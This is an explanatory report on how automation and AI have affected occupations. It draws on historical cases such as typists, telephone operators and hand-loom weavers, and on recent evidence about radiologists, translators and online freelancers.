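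Word processors and personal computers then reversed the trend. People could correct a document without retyping it and find one without a filing clerk. Office and administrative work fell from 12.7% of employment in 1980 to 6.8% in 2022. Secretaries moved to scheduling and coordinating meetings, but shared digital calendars later took over part of that work. Typists had fewer other tasks to move to. According to AARP, there were 60,400 typists in 2018, and the government expected that number to fall to 40,000 by 2028. It had already fallen to 40,400 by 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects 26,500 by 2035.

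People surely type more today than in 1980, but they do it themselves. Bessen describes the same shift in publishing. Designers used to send a page to typesetters, mark corrections on the result and send it back. Desktop publishing software made it quicker for designers to set the page themselves, so typesetters lost jobs while graphic designers gained them. Bessen also lists desktop publishers among the occupations that gained, but only 4,600 of them were left by 2025.

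### How many occupations disappeared

The cases above are famous, so they are a poor sample. Bessen also traced all 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010, checking each one that later censuses had renamed or merged into a broader category. He found that only one, the elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that another 32 vanished because demand for them fell, as with boarding-house keepers, and five because their technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

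Even the elevator operator's job disappeared slowly. Automatic elevators existed in 1900, but passengers didn't trust them for another five decades. Receptionists and security guards now do some of the operators' work, greeting visitors and directing them to the right office (ECN, 2019).

The count is good evidence against the common forecast that an occupation will disappear once machines can do most of its tasks. But it doesn't show that automation rarely puts people out of work, because an occupation that loses 95% of its workers still counts as a survivor. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still lists telephone operators, for example, though only 3,500 remained in 2025.

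Bessen also defines automation narrowly. When an airline installs a ticket kiosk, he says travellers have taken over the agent's work and doesn't call this automation. By that standard, much of what happened to tellers and typists wouldn't count either, even if they had all lost their jobs, because bank customers and office managers now do the work with better tools. The distinction matters for measuring how much labour an economy saves, but it probably matters little to a teller whose branch has closed.

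A better test in the same paper covers the growth and decline of occupations as well as their extinction. Across detailed US occupations between 1980 and 2013, an average level of computer use was associated with about 1.7% more employment growth a year. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in their industry used computers heavily, and subtracting this effect reduced the gain to 0.45% a year. Computer use was therefore associated with slightly more jobs overall and considerable movement from some occupations to others. Employers may also have bought computers for staff they were already hiring, in which case even the smaller figure overstates the effect of computers.

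### How fast the mix of occupations has changed

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measure this movement back to 1880. They sort all jobs into about 20 groups and add up how much each group's share of employment changed over a decade, counting both rises and falls as positive. They call the total "churn". Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment, which added 1.7 percentage points to churn, and business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which added 1.4.

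By this measure, churn was lowest between 1990 and 2017, during the computer age. It was highest between 1940 and 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, railway jobs disappeared and office work expanded. ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), which uses a separate count going back to 1850, also found churn at a historic low. ITIF is a think tank that campaigns for faster technological change, but Deming and colleagues reached much the same result independently.

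Churn includes every cause of change, from migration to new tastes, so a high figure doesn't prove that automation was responsible. Churn can also be low even when automation has changed people's work. With only 20 groups, the measure misses a typist who becomes a receptionist. It also misses a bookkeeper whose tasks have changed completely under the same title.

This period of stability may be ending. Office and administrative support's share of employment fell by 12% in the decade to 2012 and by 22% in the decade to 2022. The more recent decline is similar to that of farming, which lost 20% to 25% of its share per decade for a century, but office work started from a smaller share and hasn't yet been declining for as long. Retail sales jobs fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, while total employment grew by more than 19 million. Deming and colleagues suspect that online shops' use of AI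 to recommend products and manage stock contributed to the fall in retail jobs, but they can't separate its effect from that of the wider growth in online shopping. They also leave open whether the faster change since 2020 is a temporary result of the pandemic.

### Whether anyone could have picked the survivors

When automation made the products of nineteenth-century weavers, tellers until about 2010 and accountants for most of the period since 1980 cheaper, customers wanted much more of them, and some of the work still required a person from the same occupation. Demand for text also kept growing, but the typing did not stay with typists, because the people who wrote the text could now type it too.

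Analysts can look for unmet demand in advance. In VoxEU's *Automation and jobs*, Bessen expects automation to add jobs in industries where many potential customers still can't afford as much as they want. But it is hard to predict when that will stop being true. His estimates for cotton rest on nearly two centuries of data, which nobody had in 1810, and he concedes that forecasters have consistently failed to foresee major new uses of technology. Watching early price cuts is a practical substitute. If sales rise by a larger percentage than prices fall, the industry probably hasn't reached its peak.

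It has been harder to predict which tasks will still need a person. In 2013, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers classed 37 occupations as fully automatable with the technology of the time, including accountants, loan officers and couriers. Three years later, Bessen noted that none of the 37 had been fully automated. Three years is a short time, but accountants, at least, have lasted longer than that. Teller jobs, by contrast, declined unexpectedly. Someone who studied cash machines closely in 2005 would have had good reasons to expect these jobs to last, but would have missed the effect of smartphones. The government correctly forecast that typist jobs would decline, though they fell faster than it expected. But by 2018 typist jobs had been declining for decades, and it's much easier to predict that a decline will continue than to predict where one will start.

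### Whether AI breaks the pattern

Many people think this history is a poor guide to AI, because earlier machines did narrow tasks and left other tasks for workers to move to. Weavers could tend more looms, and secretaries could organise meetings. A system that can draft the letter, schedule the meeting and answer the customer may take over the new tasks as well as the old ones. In its *Monthly Labor Review* in 2022, the Bureau of Labor Statistics described a related view, that systems which learn for themselves differ fundamentally from earlier hand-coded programs and will displace workers faster. In a passage reprinted by (Roughly) Daily, Oks agrees that past technologies offer little comfort about AI.

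In Time's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*, Bessen replies that people who imagine AI automating entire jobs have an unrealistic view of both the technology and the complexity of jobs. His example of weavers answers the simplest version of the objection well. Machines took over 98% of their work and the occupation grew, so automating most of an occupation's work isn't enough to end it if the rest still needs a person. But Bessen wrote in 2018 that his argument covered only the next 10 or 20 years, and that demand would stop mattering for any occupation AI could replace completely. He expected partial automation partly because the AI of the time failed badly at many tasks people do. That reason is much weaker now that the same chatbot can write, research and code.

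Deming and colleagues argue instead that broad technologies aren't new. Steam, electricity and computers also slowly affected most of the economy. Twenty years after Edison's light bulb of 1879, only 3% of US homes had electric lighting. Factories took until the early 1920s to electrify half their capacity, partly because owners had to redesign them to benefit. Deming and colleagues expect AI's effects to take decades too. Generative AI has spread much faster than electric light did, but it is involved in only a small share of work hours, so firms may still have most of the redesigning ahead of them. This argument is about the speed of change, though, and AI could still replace workers slowly. The comparison with electricity is also limited, because electricity reached nearly every occupation without being able to do most of the tasks in any office job.

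In Forked Lightning, Deming concedes part of the objection. He expects AI to eventually eliminate the jobs of administrative assistants and financial clerks, though perhaps not for half a century, because those jobs exist to make information cheaper to store and pass on. He is less sure about jobs that involve analysis and decisions. He argues that people reason well from very little data, and that if two competing firms use the same AI to plan strategy, the one with the better human in charge will win. He accepts that this holds only while a person can improve on the AI's decisions often enough to be worth paying, and says he is extrapolating from the AI of 2024 and only into the near future.

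## What happened to displaced workers, and where did new work come from?

An occupation can survive, and even grow, while the people who used to work in it lose their jobs. American cotton mills employed more weavers over the nineteenth century, but many of them were young women from farms rather than former hand weavers. To learn what automation did to workers, researchers have to follow the same people for years and compare them with similar people whose jobs weren't automated.

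### Telephone operators

In 1920, callers in most American cities had to ask an operator to connect them, which she did by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 2% of working women in the United States were operators, and AT&T, which ran most of the telephone network, was the country's largest employer. Mechanical exchanges then took over local calls. The dial on a new telephone sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until they completed the circuit.

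Cities switched to dialling at different times, and *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares them. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. The study covers more than 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. Each switch took a few minutes, and the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

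These women were difficult to follow because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees posted online by amateur genealogists to find about 27,000 operators in the next census, up to ten years after their city switched. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in her neighbourhood, then checked whether the gap between them differed in cities that hadn't switched.

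Operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators at the next census, so about a third fewer stayed than would have otherwise. That is a small effect for a job that nearly vanished, but up to 40% of operators left each year anyway. Women over 25, more of whom had made the job a career, became about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, the switch raised the chance of moving to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. Few found other work at the telephone company or at private switchboards.

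The census probably understates these losses. It recorded each woman's occupation only once a decade, so a year without work could go unrecorded, and the study has to infer her pay from what her occupation typically paid. In a 1933 government survey that Feigenbaum and Gross also cite, 51 of 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities were working a year later, 18 of them for the telephone company again. Many had been unemployed in the meantime and now earned less.

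Women who reached working age after the switch did better. The figures below show how the jobs of young, white, American-born women changed. (AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940.)

| Change in share of working women, in percentage points | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
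| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |

Secretarial jobs paid about as well as switchboard work, but restaurant jobs paid less, so the youngest women lost pay even if they found work. Because employment shares must add up to 100%, the share in some other jobs had to rise. But if the women had moved into other jobs in proportion to the size of those jobs, the share in restaurant work would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

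The finding that young women's overall employment didn't fall is uncertain. The best estimate is almost exactly zero change, but the lost jobs had employed only 0.66% of all women in this group, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. The data are therefore only weak evidence against the possibility that nothing replaced the lost jobs. They also show no clear fall in young women's wages, but can't rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

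Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that such employers had long wanted these workers but couldn't compete with the telephone company. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea that new tasks restore demand for labour, although the growth depended on employers having money to spend. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch.

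Young people starting work adjusted best in this case, and they are also the group at the center of the worry about entry-level hiring since 2022. But those who would previously have become operators could find work in offices that were hiring quickly, and AI may take over much of that office work too. People also had more time to adjust to the automation of telephone exchanges. Inventors had a working mechanical exchange in the 1890s, but AT&T didn't convert its last telephones to mechanical switching until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute much of the delay to how connecting calls was tied to nearly everything else the company did.

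### Swedish workers in declining occupations

Most occupations shrink more gradually than telephone operation did in any one city. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013 and compared those in declining occupations with similar workers in other occupations. They used employment forecasts for each occupation to isolate declines that workers couldn't have foreseen, because the most capable people might avoid an occupation they expect to decline, leaving behind workers who would have earned less anyway. The Swedish records also let them compare people with similar cognitive and other skills.

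Occupational decline reduced workers' total earnings over those 28 years by no more than 2% to 5% on average, or about seven to seventeen months of average pay. Workers earned less while employed, worked fewer years, and spent more time unemployed or retraining. Edin and colleagues reported in the 2019 version of the study that losses were considerably larger for people who had started near the bottom of their occupation's pay scale, who were not necessarily badly paid by national standards. Employers cutting staff may let these workers go first, and their next employers may value their experience less.

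The average loss is surprisingly small, and it is the best evidence in this section that workers can adapt to a declining occupation. But most of these workers had years to adapt, in a country that spends heavily on retraining and unemployment benefits. The study also measures losses relative to other workers, so it would miss any harm automation did to everyone's pay.

### Hand-loom weavers

Britain's hand-loom weavers fared much worse. By the usual historical estimates, about 240,000 people wove cotton by hand in the 1820s, and only about 40,000 still did in 1850. Their typical earnings fell from more than 20 shillings a week in the best years of the early 1800s to about 6 shillings in 1830. Prices fell too, but by much less.

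British hand weavers' earnings had already fallen by more than half by 1820, when the country had only about 14,000 power looms, so machines weren't the only cause. Plain weaving was quick to learn, so people kept entering the trade, including soldiers discharged after the Napoleonic Wars and migrants from Ireland. As power looms spread, they pushed down the price of cloth, and hand weavers could compete only by accepting less for each yard. They often couldn't move to a mill, because mills preferred to hire women and teenagers, whom they could pay less.

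Headcounts would not have shown most of this, because the number of hand weavers was still close to its peak in 1830, when their earnings had already collapsed. Telephone operators lost their jobs suddenly and had to look for others, while many weavers kept theirs for decades and became poor. The adjustment lasted the entire working life of a weaver who was twenty when earnings began to fall.

### How researchers count new work

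Over the same two centuries, people started doing jobs that hadn't existed before. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) traces these jobs through the US census, which asks people to describe their occupation in their own words. Census staff look up each answer in an index of about 30,000 job titles. When they keep finding a title that doesn't fit, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared each decade's index with the previous one and discarded titles that merely reworded old ones, which gave them a list of new titles for every decade since 1940. "Airplane designer" appeared in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

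The number of people in new work does not measure how many jobs innovation has added. A title can enter the index long after people start doing the work, as the sommeliers show. Many new titles are also specialised versions of old ones. An electrician who installs solar panels has a new title, but might otherwise have been wiring houses.

Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of US workers in 2018 had job titles added after 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs. Since the census doesn't publish how many people hold each title, they assume that workers are spread evenly across the titles in an occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they count 5% of its workers as doing new work.

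This assumption is a poor one for recent titles. A follow-up study, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), used the job descriptions that people wrote on their survey forms. It found that 18.3% of workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970, whereas the older method would have given about a third. The direct count may be slightly low, because the study required a closer match before classing a job as new. The 60% figure is probably still too high, but perhaps by a smaller proportion, because titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had much longer to attract workers.

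### Patents that augment and patents that automate

To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of every ordinary US patent for an invention issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. One was its list of job titles in the census index, which indicates what the occupation produces. The other was a government description of the tasks its workers perform. They used software to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers, and kept the closest 15% of matches.

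A patent counts as augmenting if it resembles the titles and as automating if it resembles the tasks. "Augmenting" here means improving or extending what an occupation offers its customers, which is broader than helping a person do an existing task. A 1999 method for strengthening fingernails augmented the work of nail technicians, while a 1976 machine for processing mail automated the work of mail handlers. A single patent can do both, as with a system for securing data that augmented the work of computer scientists and automated that of office machine operators.

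Augmenting patents predict new job titles. Occupations with 10% more of them gained new titles about 2% faster over a decade. Automating patents made no clear difference once the study accounted for the augmenting ones. The two kinds also had opposite effects on employment. In the simplest version of the analysis, which compares occupations within the same industry,

employment growth per decade (%) = 1.51 × ln(A) − 2.27 × ln(M) + other factors

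where A is the number of augmenting patents linked to an occupation and M is the number of automating ones, both weighted by how often later patents cite them. Doubling A adds 1.51 × 0.69, or about 1 percentage point, to growth per decade. Doubling M subtracts about 1.6 points.

These correlations could be misleading, because inventors may be drawn to occupations that are already growing. Autor and colleagues therefore looked for breakthrough patents, which differ from the patents before them but resemble those that come after. Breakthroughs tend to set off a wave of related patents about 20 years later, and an occupation's later growth is unlikely to have caused the earlier breakthroughs. When the researchers use only the variation in later patents that breakthroughs explain, the estimated effects are larger, at 4.37 for augmenting patents and −4.02 for automating ones. This is good evidence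 that both effects are real, provided the breakthroughs affected jobs only through the later patents.

The size of the net effect is much less certain. Occupations that attract many augmenting patents usually attract many automating ones too, with a correlation of 0.74 since 1980. If both kinds double, an occupation loses about half a point of growth per decade in the simple estimates and gains about a quarter of a point in the breakthrough estimates. The two effects therefore nearly cancel out for many occupations. The estimates also compare occupations with each other, so they can't show whether innovation increased the total number of jobs.

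New work also depends on what people want to buy. New job titles appeared more slowly in occupations that faced competition from Chinese imports, and faster in those that gained customers as the population's age structure changed. Such demand helps explain new work in care and personal services, where few inventions augment what workers offer.

### What changed after 1980

Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-wage factory and office jobs. Since then, it has mostly been in well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. For people without a college education, new jobs in personal and health services have largely replaced new production and clerical jobs.

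Autor and colleagues also find signs that automating patents have reduced employment more strongly since 1980, while augmenting patents haven't increased it more than before. The link between augmenting patents and new job titles also weakened. Before 1980, 10% more of these patents went with about 2.6% faster growth in new titles, compared with 1.4% afterwards. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too rough to draw a definite conclusion about the balance between automation and augmentation, because a given number of patents may not represent the same amount of innovation in both periods. There is stronger evidence that new work has moved away from middle-paid jobs, since the 2026 study found the same shift in individual workers' descriptions of their jobs.

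### Who gets the new jobs

The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a summary of the follow-up study, describes new work as "a key force offsetting the effects of automation". That may be true for the economy as a whole, but the people who get the new jobs are often not those who lost the old ones. Autor and colleagues find that workers under 30 are the most likely to do new work and those aged 55 to 64 are the least likely. Among people in the same occupation, industry and county, those with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than those who finished only high school.

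New work also pays about 17% more on average, mostly because new job titles are more common in well-paid occupations. Among similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county, the difference shrinks to 1.8%. It is 3.8% for titles that come from new technology and 1% for other new titles. Autor and colleagues attribute the extra pay to scarce expertise, and expect it to fade as more people learn the work. Consistent with this, jobs introduced between 2000 and 2018 pay almost 5% more than comparable old ones, while jobs from the 1970s pay no more. But newer jobs might be inherently better paid, and some of the people who take them might have earned more in any job.

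### Jobs created by AI

Neither study can count the jobs that generative AI has created, because the latest titles in their data date from 2018. The index had already listed "artificial intelligence specialist" for almost two decades by then, so a count of these specialists would include many people whose jobs have nothing to do with chatbots. Other researchers look for new work in job advertisements, which appear much sooner than census titles. But an advertisement for an accountant who can use AI describes a change in an existing job, and an advertised job may never be filled. A useful count would need to identify people whose work wouldn't exist without AI and subtract those who would have been doing similar work under another title.

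## What happened to radiologists, translators and freelancers?

Census job titles change too slowly to show how AI is affecting work, but some workers have been exposed to it for years. Google Translate became a phone app in 2010, software that reads medical scans improved quickly from the mid-2010s, and ChatGPT became available to online freelancers and their clients in November 2022. Since these tools arrived, radiologists have become more numerous and better paid, translators have become worse off, and freelancers have done well or badly depending on what they sell.

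### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, according to Chicago Booth Review. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration listed 1,614 AI medical devices, according to IntuitionLabs. Of the 1,451 authorised by the end of 2025, 76% were for radiology.

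FDA clearance doesn't prove that a product helps patients. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 0.3% of the cleared radiology tools have a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, notes that a tool's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that didn't supply its training data. An earlier generation of software helped to read about 74% of US mammograms (breast X-rays) by 2010, yet in a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted it did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers.

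American hospitals want more radiologists than they can hire. The number in practice has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026 there were 7,469 open posts, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Mousa gives a lower average income for 2025, $520,000, which is 48% more than in 2015. Total US employment also grew by roughly 10% over the decade and prices rose by about a third, so radiologists more or less kept their share of the workforce, and their real pay rose by perhaps a tenth. That is still far from what Hinton expected. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had made the prediction too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

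### How much of the job is reading scans

Mousa and Gans point out that radiologists do much besides reading images, which takes only about a third of their time. That figure comes from one small study, described in *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013). An observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area for 154 hours in the autumn of 2012, all on day shifts. The radiologists spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images and 12.7% deciding how scans should be done. Another 43.8% went on other work, such as supervising scans, performing procedures, teaching and talking to doctors and patients.

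*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) gives a figure of 66.7%, which combines the Vancouver data with a study of a single trainee specialist and counts performing procedures together with interpreting the results. Neither number describes every radiologist. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded an AI company, used to read 150 to 200 studies per night shift. Many radiologists now read scans from home and hardly ever meet a patient. Task variety therefore protects some radiologists much better than others.

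Langlotz, who teaches radiology at Stanford, also estimated how much time AI could save on each task within five years, using published evidence where it existed and personal judgement elsewhere. Two uses would save far more time than the rest. Software that drafts reports would save 20% of reading time in the central estimate. Software that clears normal images with no human involved would remove 40% of ordinary X-rays and 50% of mammograms from radiologists' workload, but only 3% of other scans. Together, these two uses would cut reading time to 48% of its former level for X-rays (0.6 × 0.8) and about 78% for CT scans (0.97 × 0.8). The approved tools that mark suspicious spots or move urgent cases up the queue save almost no time, because a radiologist still has to read every image.

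Langlotz projects that AI will cut radiologists' total hours by 33%, with a range of 14% to 49%, and expects growth in scanning to more than make up the difference. That looks optimistic given the paper's own numbers. To keep total hours steady, the volume of scans would have to grow by 49% in five years (1 ÷ 0.67 = 1.49). CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, which is at most 41% every five years. At that rate, radiologists would work about 5% fewer hours. The current shortage of radiologists could absorb that fall, and Langlotz thinks hospitals will probably adopt the tools too unevenly to save the full 33%. The forecast that radiologists will keep their jobs therefore depends on the shortage and slow adoption as well as on demand.

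### Why there are more scans to read

Demand for scans did respond strongly the last time reading them became faster, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Mousa cites a study of Vancouver General Hospital, where radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. The typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient sent home from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%, and Mousa reports that no radiologists were laid off. Patients with insurance seldom pay the full price of a scan, so shorter waits probably raised demand the way lower prices do in other markets. Scanners also became faster in those years, so quicker reading can't explain the whole increase.

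Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make imaging cheaper and faster, but the population was also ageing and more Americans had gained health insurance. AI may not have had much effect on radiologists' time yet. One estimate from 2024 was that only 48% of radiologists used it, and the tools most of them could buy saved little time. So radiology's growth since 2016 is good evidence against Hinton's forecast, but weak evidence that AI creates work for radiologists. That claim can't be tested until radiologists need much less time for each scan.

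### Rules and liability

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", if regulation allowed it. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that Katz wants AI to read mammograms first and radiologists to check those it flags as abnormal.

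Several US rules limit how far AI can replace radiologists. The FDA requires a doctor to read the scan and sign the chart when a hospital uses an assistive tool, and it demands much stronger evidence for a tool that works alone. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. According to *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026), the FDA also rejected a request in September 2026 from the Australian company Harrison.ai to let makers of already cleared products skip its review for some new ones.

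Even without these rules, a hospital would need insurance. Mousa found malpractice policies that cover only readings a doctor has reviewed, and one insurer sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Gans argues that insurers' caution reflects a real danger and would survive deregulation. A fault in widely used software could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed, whereas a careless radiologist harms one at a time. Some software makers accept the risk themselves. IDx-DR has screened eyes for diabetic damage without a doctor since the FDA authorised it in 2018, and its maker promises to cover a clinic's losses if the software makes a mistake while the clinic follows the instructions.

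### Systems that read scans alone

Europe has gone further. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received a European certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. All other cases still go to at least one radiologist. A monitoring system tracks each clinic's equipment, cancer detection and recall rate, and returns the clinic to full human reading if any of these moves outside set limits. Around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, and European programmes have two people read each one, so the software could save a lot of reading.

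The main study behind the certificate doesn't show how safe it is for AI to clear mammograms alone. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the study, which covered 463,094 women in Germany, tested AI as an aid to two human readers and let radiologists choose when to use it. A trial in *Nature Medicine*, summarised by the Institut national du cancer (2026), provides more direct evidence. It assessed the mammograms of 31,301 women in two ways, once by two radiologists and once with AI, which passed the low-risk images as normal and left the rest to radiologists. Because both methods covered the same women, differences between patients can't explain the results. The AI method cut reading work by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per thousand women. But it also called back 14.8% more women for further tests,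 which exceeded the trial's safety margin and would create some extra work.

Programmes that keep a person on every case save less work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a 44.3% cut in workload in a Swedish trial and 33.5% in Denmark, where the Capital Region already uses AI in routine screening. The Lithuanian company Oxipit has European certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own, and a Dutch university hospital has adopted its products. General report-writing models are much less ready. The Radiological Society of North America describes a comparison of four generative models on chest X-rays in which 28% to 67% of the reports were acceptable and 5% to 55% contained invented findings.

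Vara itself doesn't expect screening programmes to switch immediately, because they follow national guidelines that haven't had an autonomous system to consider until now. As of 2026, there is good evidence that AI can take over most of the reading in one kind of screening, but no evidence yet that radiologists have lost jobs as a result.

### Translators

Translators have far less legal protection. In most cases nobody needs a licence to translate a product manual, and a customer who will accept a rough version can produce one in seconds without a translator.

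Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States to see how the use of Google Translate affected translators' employment after 2010. A simple comparison could hide job losses, because a city with many new immigrants might both use the app more and need more translators. They therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use the app but shouldn't affect translators' employment in any other way. Both methods linked heavier use to lower employment of translators. They estimate that about 28,000 fewer translator jobs appeared between 2010 and 2023 than would have without the software, according to an account on Convoco.

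That comes to roughly 2,000 jobs a year. Most would not have appeared as dismissals, because for much of the period the software only slowed the occupation's growth. The decline came later, and the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that the number of translators has fallen markedly in the past five years, that their share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak, and that their wages have slipped. Translation software improved greatly over those years, but the pandemic also disrupted travel and business, and we can't tell from a national trend how much each contributed.

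Translators' remaining work increasingly consists of correcting machine drafts. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in Chemjobber (2023), found rapid growth in such services, which cost customers about 40% less than conventional translation. If translators receive the same share of the price as before, they have to complete two-thirds more text to earn the same money (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). A good draft may make that possible, but a fluent one with a few serious errors may not, because the translator still has to compare every sentence with the original. Correcting drafts counts as augmentation, but it can lower pay if the price falls faster than the work speeds up.

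In 2023 Lee also found that translators of legal and medical texts were doing better, because mistakes are expensive and clients would pay extra for human quality. One translator said people had been predicting the end of the profession for ten years without it happening. The later figures suggest that the warnings were premature but partly right that the profession would decline.

The effect reaches beyond translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey also analysed millions of job advertisements and found slower growth in demand for foreign-language skills in other occupations. An export manager who speaks Spanish has less of an advantage over one who doesn't if both can translate an email instantly.

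### Freelancers

On platforms such as Upwork, clients advertise single pieces of work, such as an article, a logo or a web page, and freelancers compete for them. The platforms record each job and payment, which lets researchers see changes within weeks. Most of the studies compare work that ChatGPT can do with work it can't, before and after its launch, and assume that nobody had prepared for the launch.

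In one of the first of these comparisons, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers offering writing services got 2% fewer jobs per month after ChatGPT's release and earned 5% less, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Earnings fell by more than the number of jobs, so each job probably paid less too. Freelancers who made images also lost work and income after image generators such as Midjourney appeared. In some of the comparisons, highly rated freelancers did no better than others. These estimates cover the tools' first months, when they were much weaker, and the losses may well be larger now.

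Other studies measure how many jobs clients advertise. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which reviews this research, reports that Ozge Demirci and colleagues found a 17% drop in advertisements for image creation. It also describes a study in which Ole Teutloff and colleagues sorted freelance work by whether AI could replace it or would complement it. Demand fell for replaceable work such as writing and translation, most sharply for short jobs. In work that AI complements, such as programming machine-learning systems, demand rose for skilled freelancers but fell for novices.

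*AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023) proposes an explanation for why AI helps some workers and harms others. While AI is fairly weak at an occupation's work, improvements make workers more productive. Beyond a certain point, further improvements let clients do without them. After ChatGPT's release, translators on the platform completed fewer jobs and earned less, while web developers completed more and earned more. The total number of completed jobs moved the same way in each market, so the web developers weren't simply taking work from competitors. Under this theory, their gains could reverse as AI improves, and AI coding tools have improved greatly since 2023.

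More recent data come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, which compares what people used ChatGPT for in early 2025 with what clients had requested on Upwork two years earlier. Of 63 categories of work, 43 fit the expected pattern, in which categories with relatively heavy ChatGPT use lost share on Upwork and those with light use gained it. Work that called for specialised implementation or production held up better. Six categories gained share despite heavy ChatGPT use, and 14 lost share despite light use, so AI was far from the only influence. A category can also gain share while it shrinks, if the rest of the market shrinks faster.

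Many freelancers find that AI both helps them work and replaces some of their work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, of whom 21 used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing work, and 13 were in both groups. A graphic designer said that AI takes at most fifteen minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days. That is a large gain in productivity for someone with plenty of clients, but the clients can use the same software.

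### Why freelance work changes first

An employer who automates a fifth of an employee's tasks still needs someone to do the rest. To save money, the employer must find more work for that person or combine several jobs into fewer, and dismissals may be slow and costly. But a client who used to buy product descriptions from a freelancer can just stop buying them. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) similarly argues that work on freelance platforms is especially vulnerable to sudden changes in demand because it is mostly short-term and on demand. The finding that short jobs fell most fits this explanation, because a long project is more like ordinary employment and usually combines several tasks.

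Data from freelance platforms may give early warning of which tasks AI can take over, but they overstate how many jobs will be lost. Some of the lost work may have moved to employees. If a company's marketing staff use ChatGPT to write what they once bought from a freelancer, the staff take on the task, but platform data show only the freelancer's loss. Comparisons between groups of freelancers can also be distorted, because some who lose writing jobs start competing for other work, which lowers earnings in the groups researchers use as a benchmark.

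### How well the theory fits

Garicano and colleagues argue that people lose jobs when AI can do a task separately from the rest of the job and lower prices don't increase demand much. Freelance writing and much of translation clearly meet the first condition. Radiology comes closer to meeting it than is usually assumed, since hospitals already send scans to remote radiologists who do little else but read them. If having a variety of tasks were the main protection, these radiologists should have lost their jobs first. The shortage figures don't count them separately, so this isn't a conclusive test, but a simpler explanation for radiologists' job security is that public insurance pays only if a doctor does the final reading.

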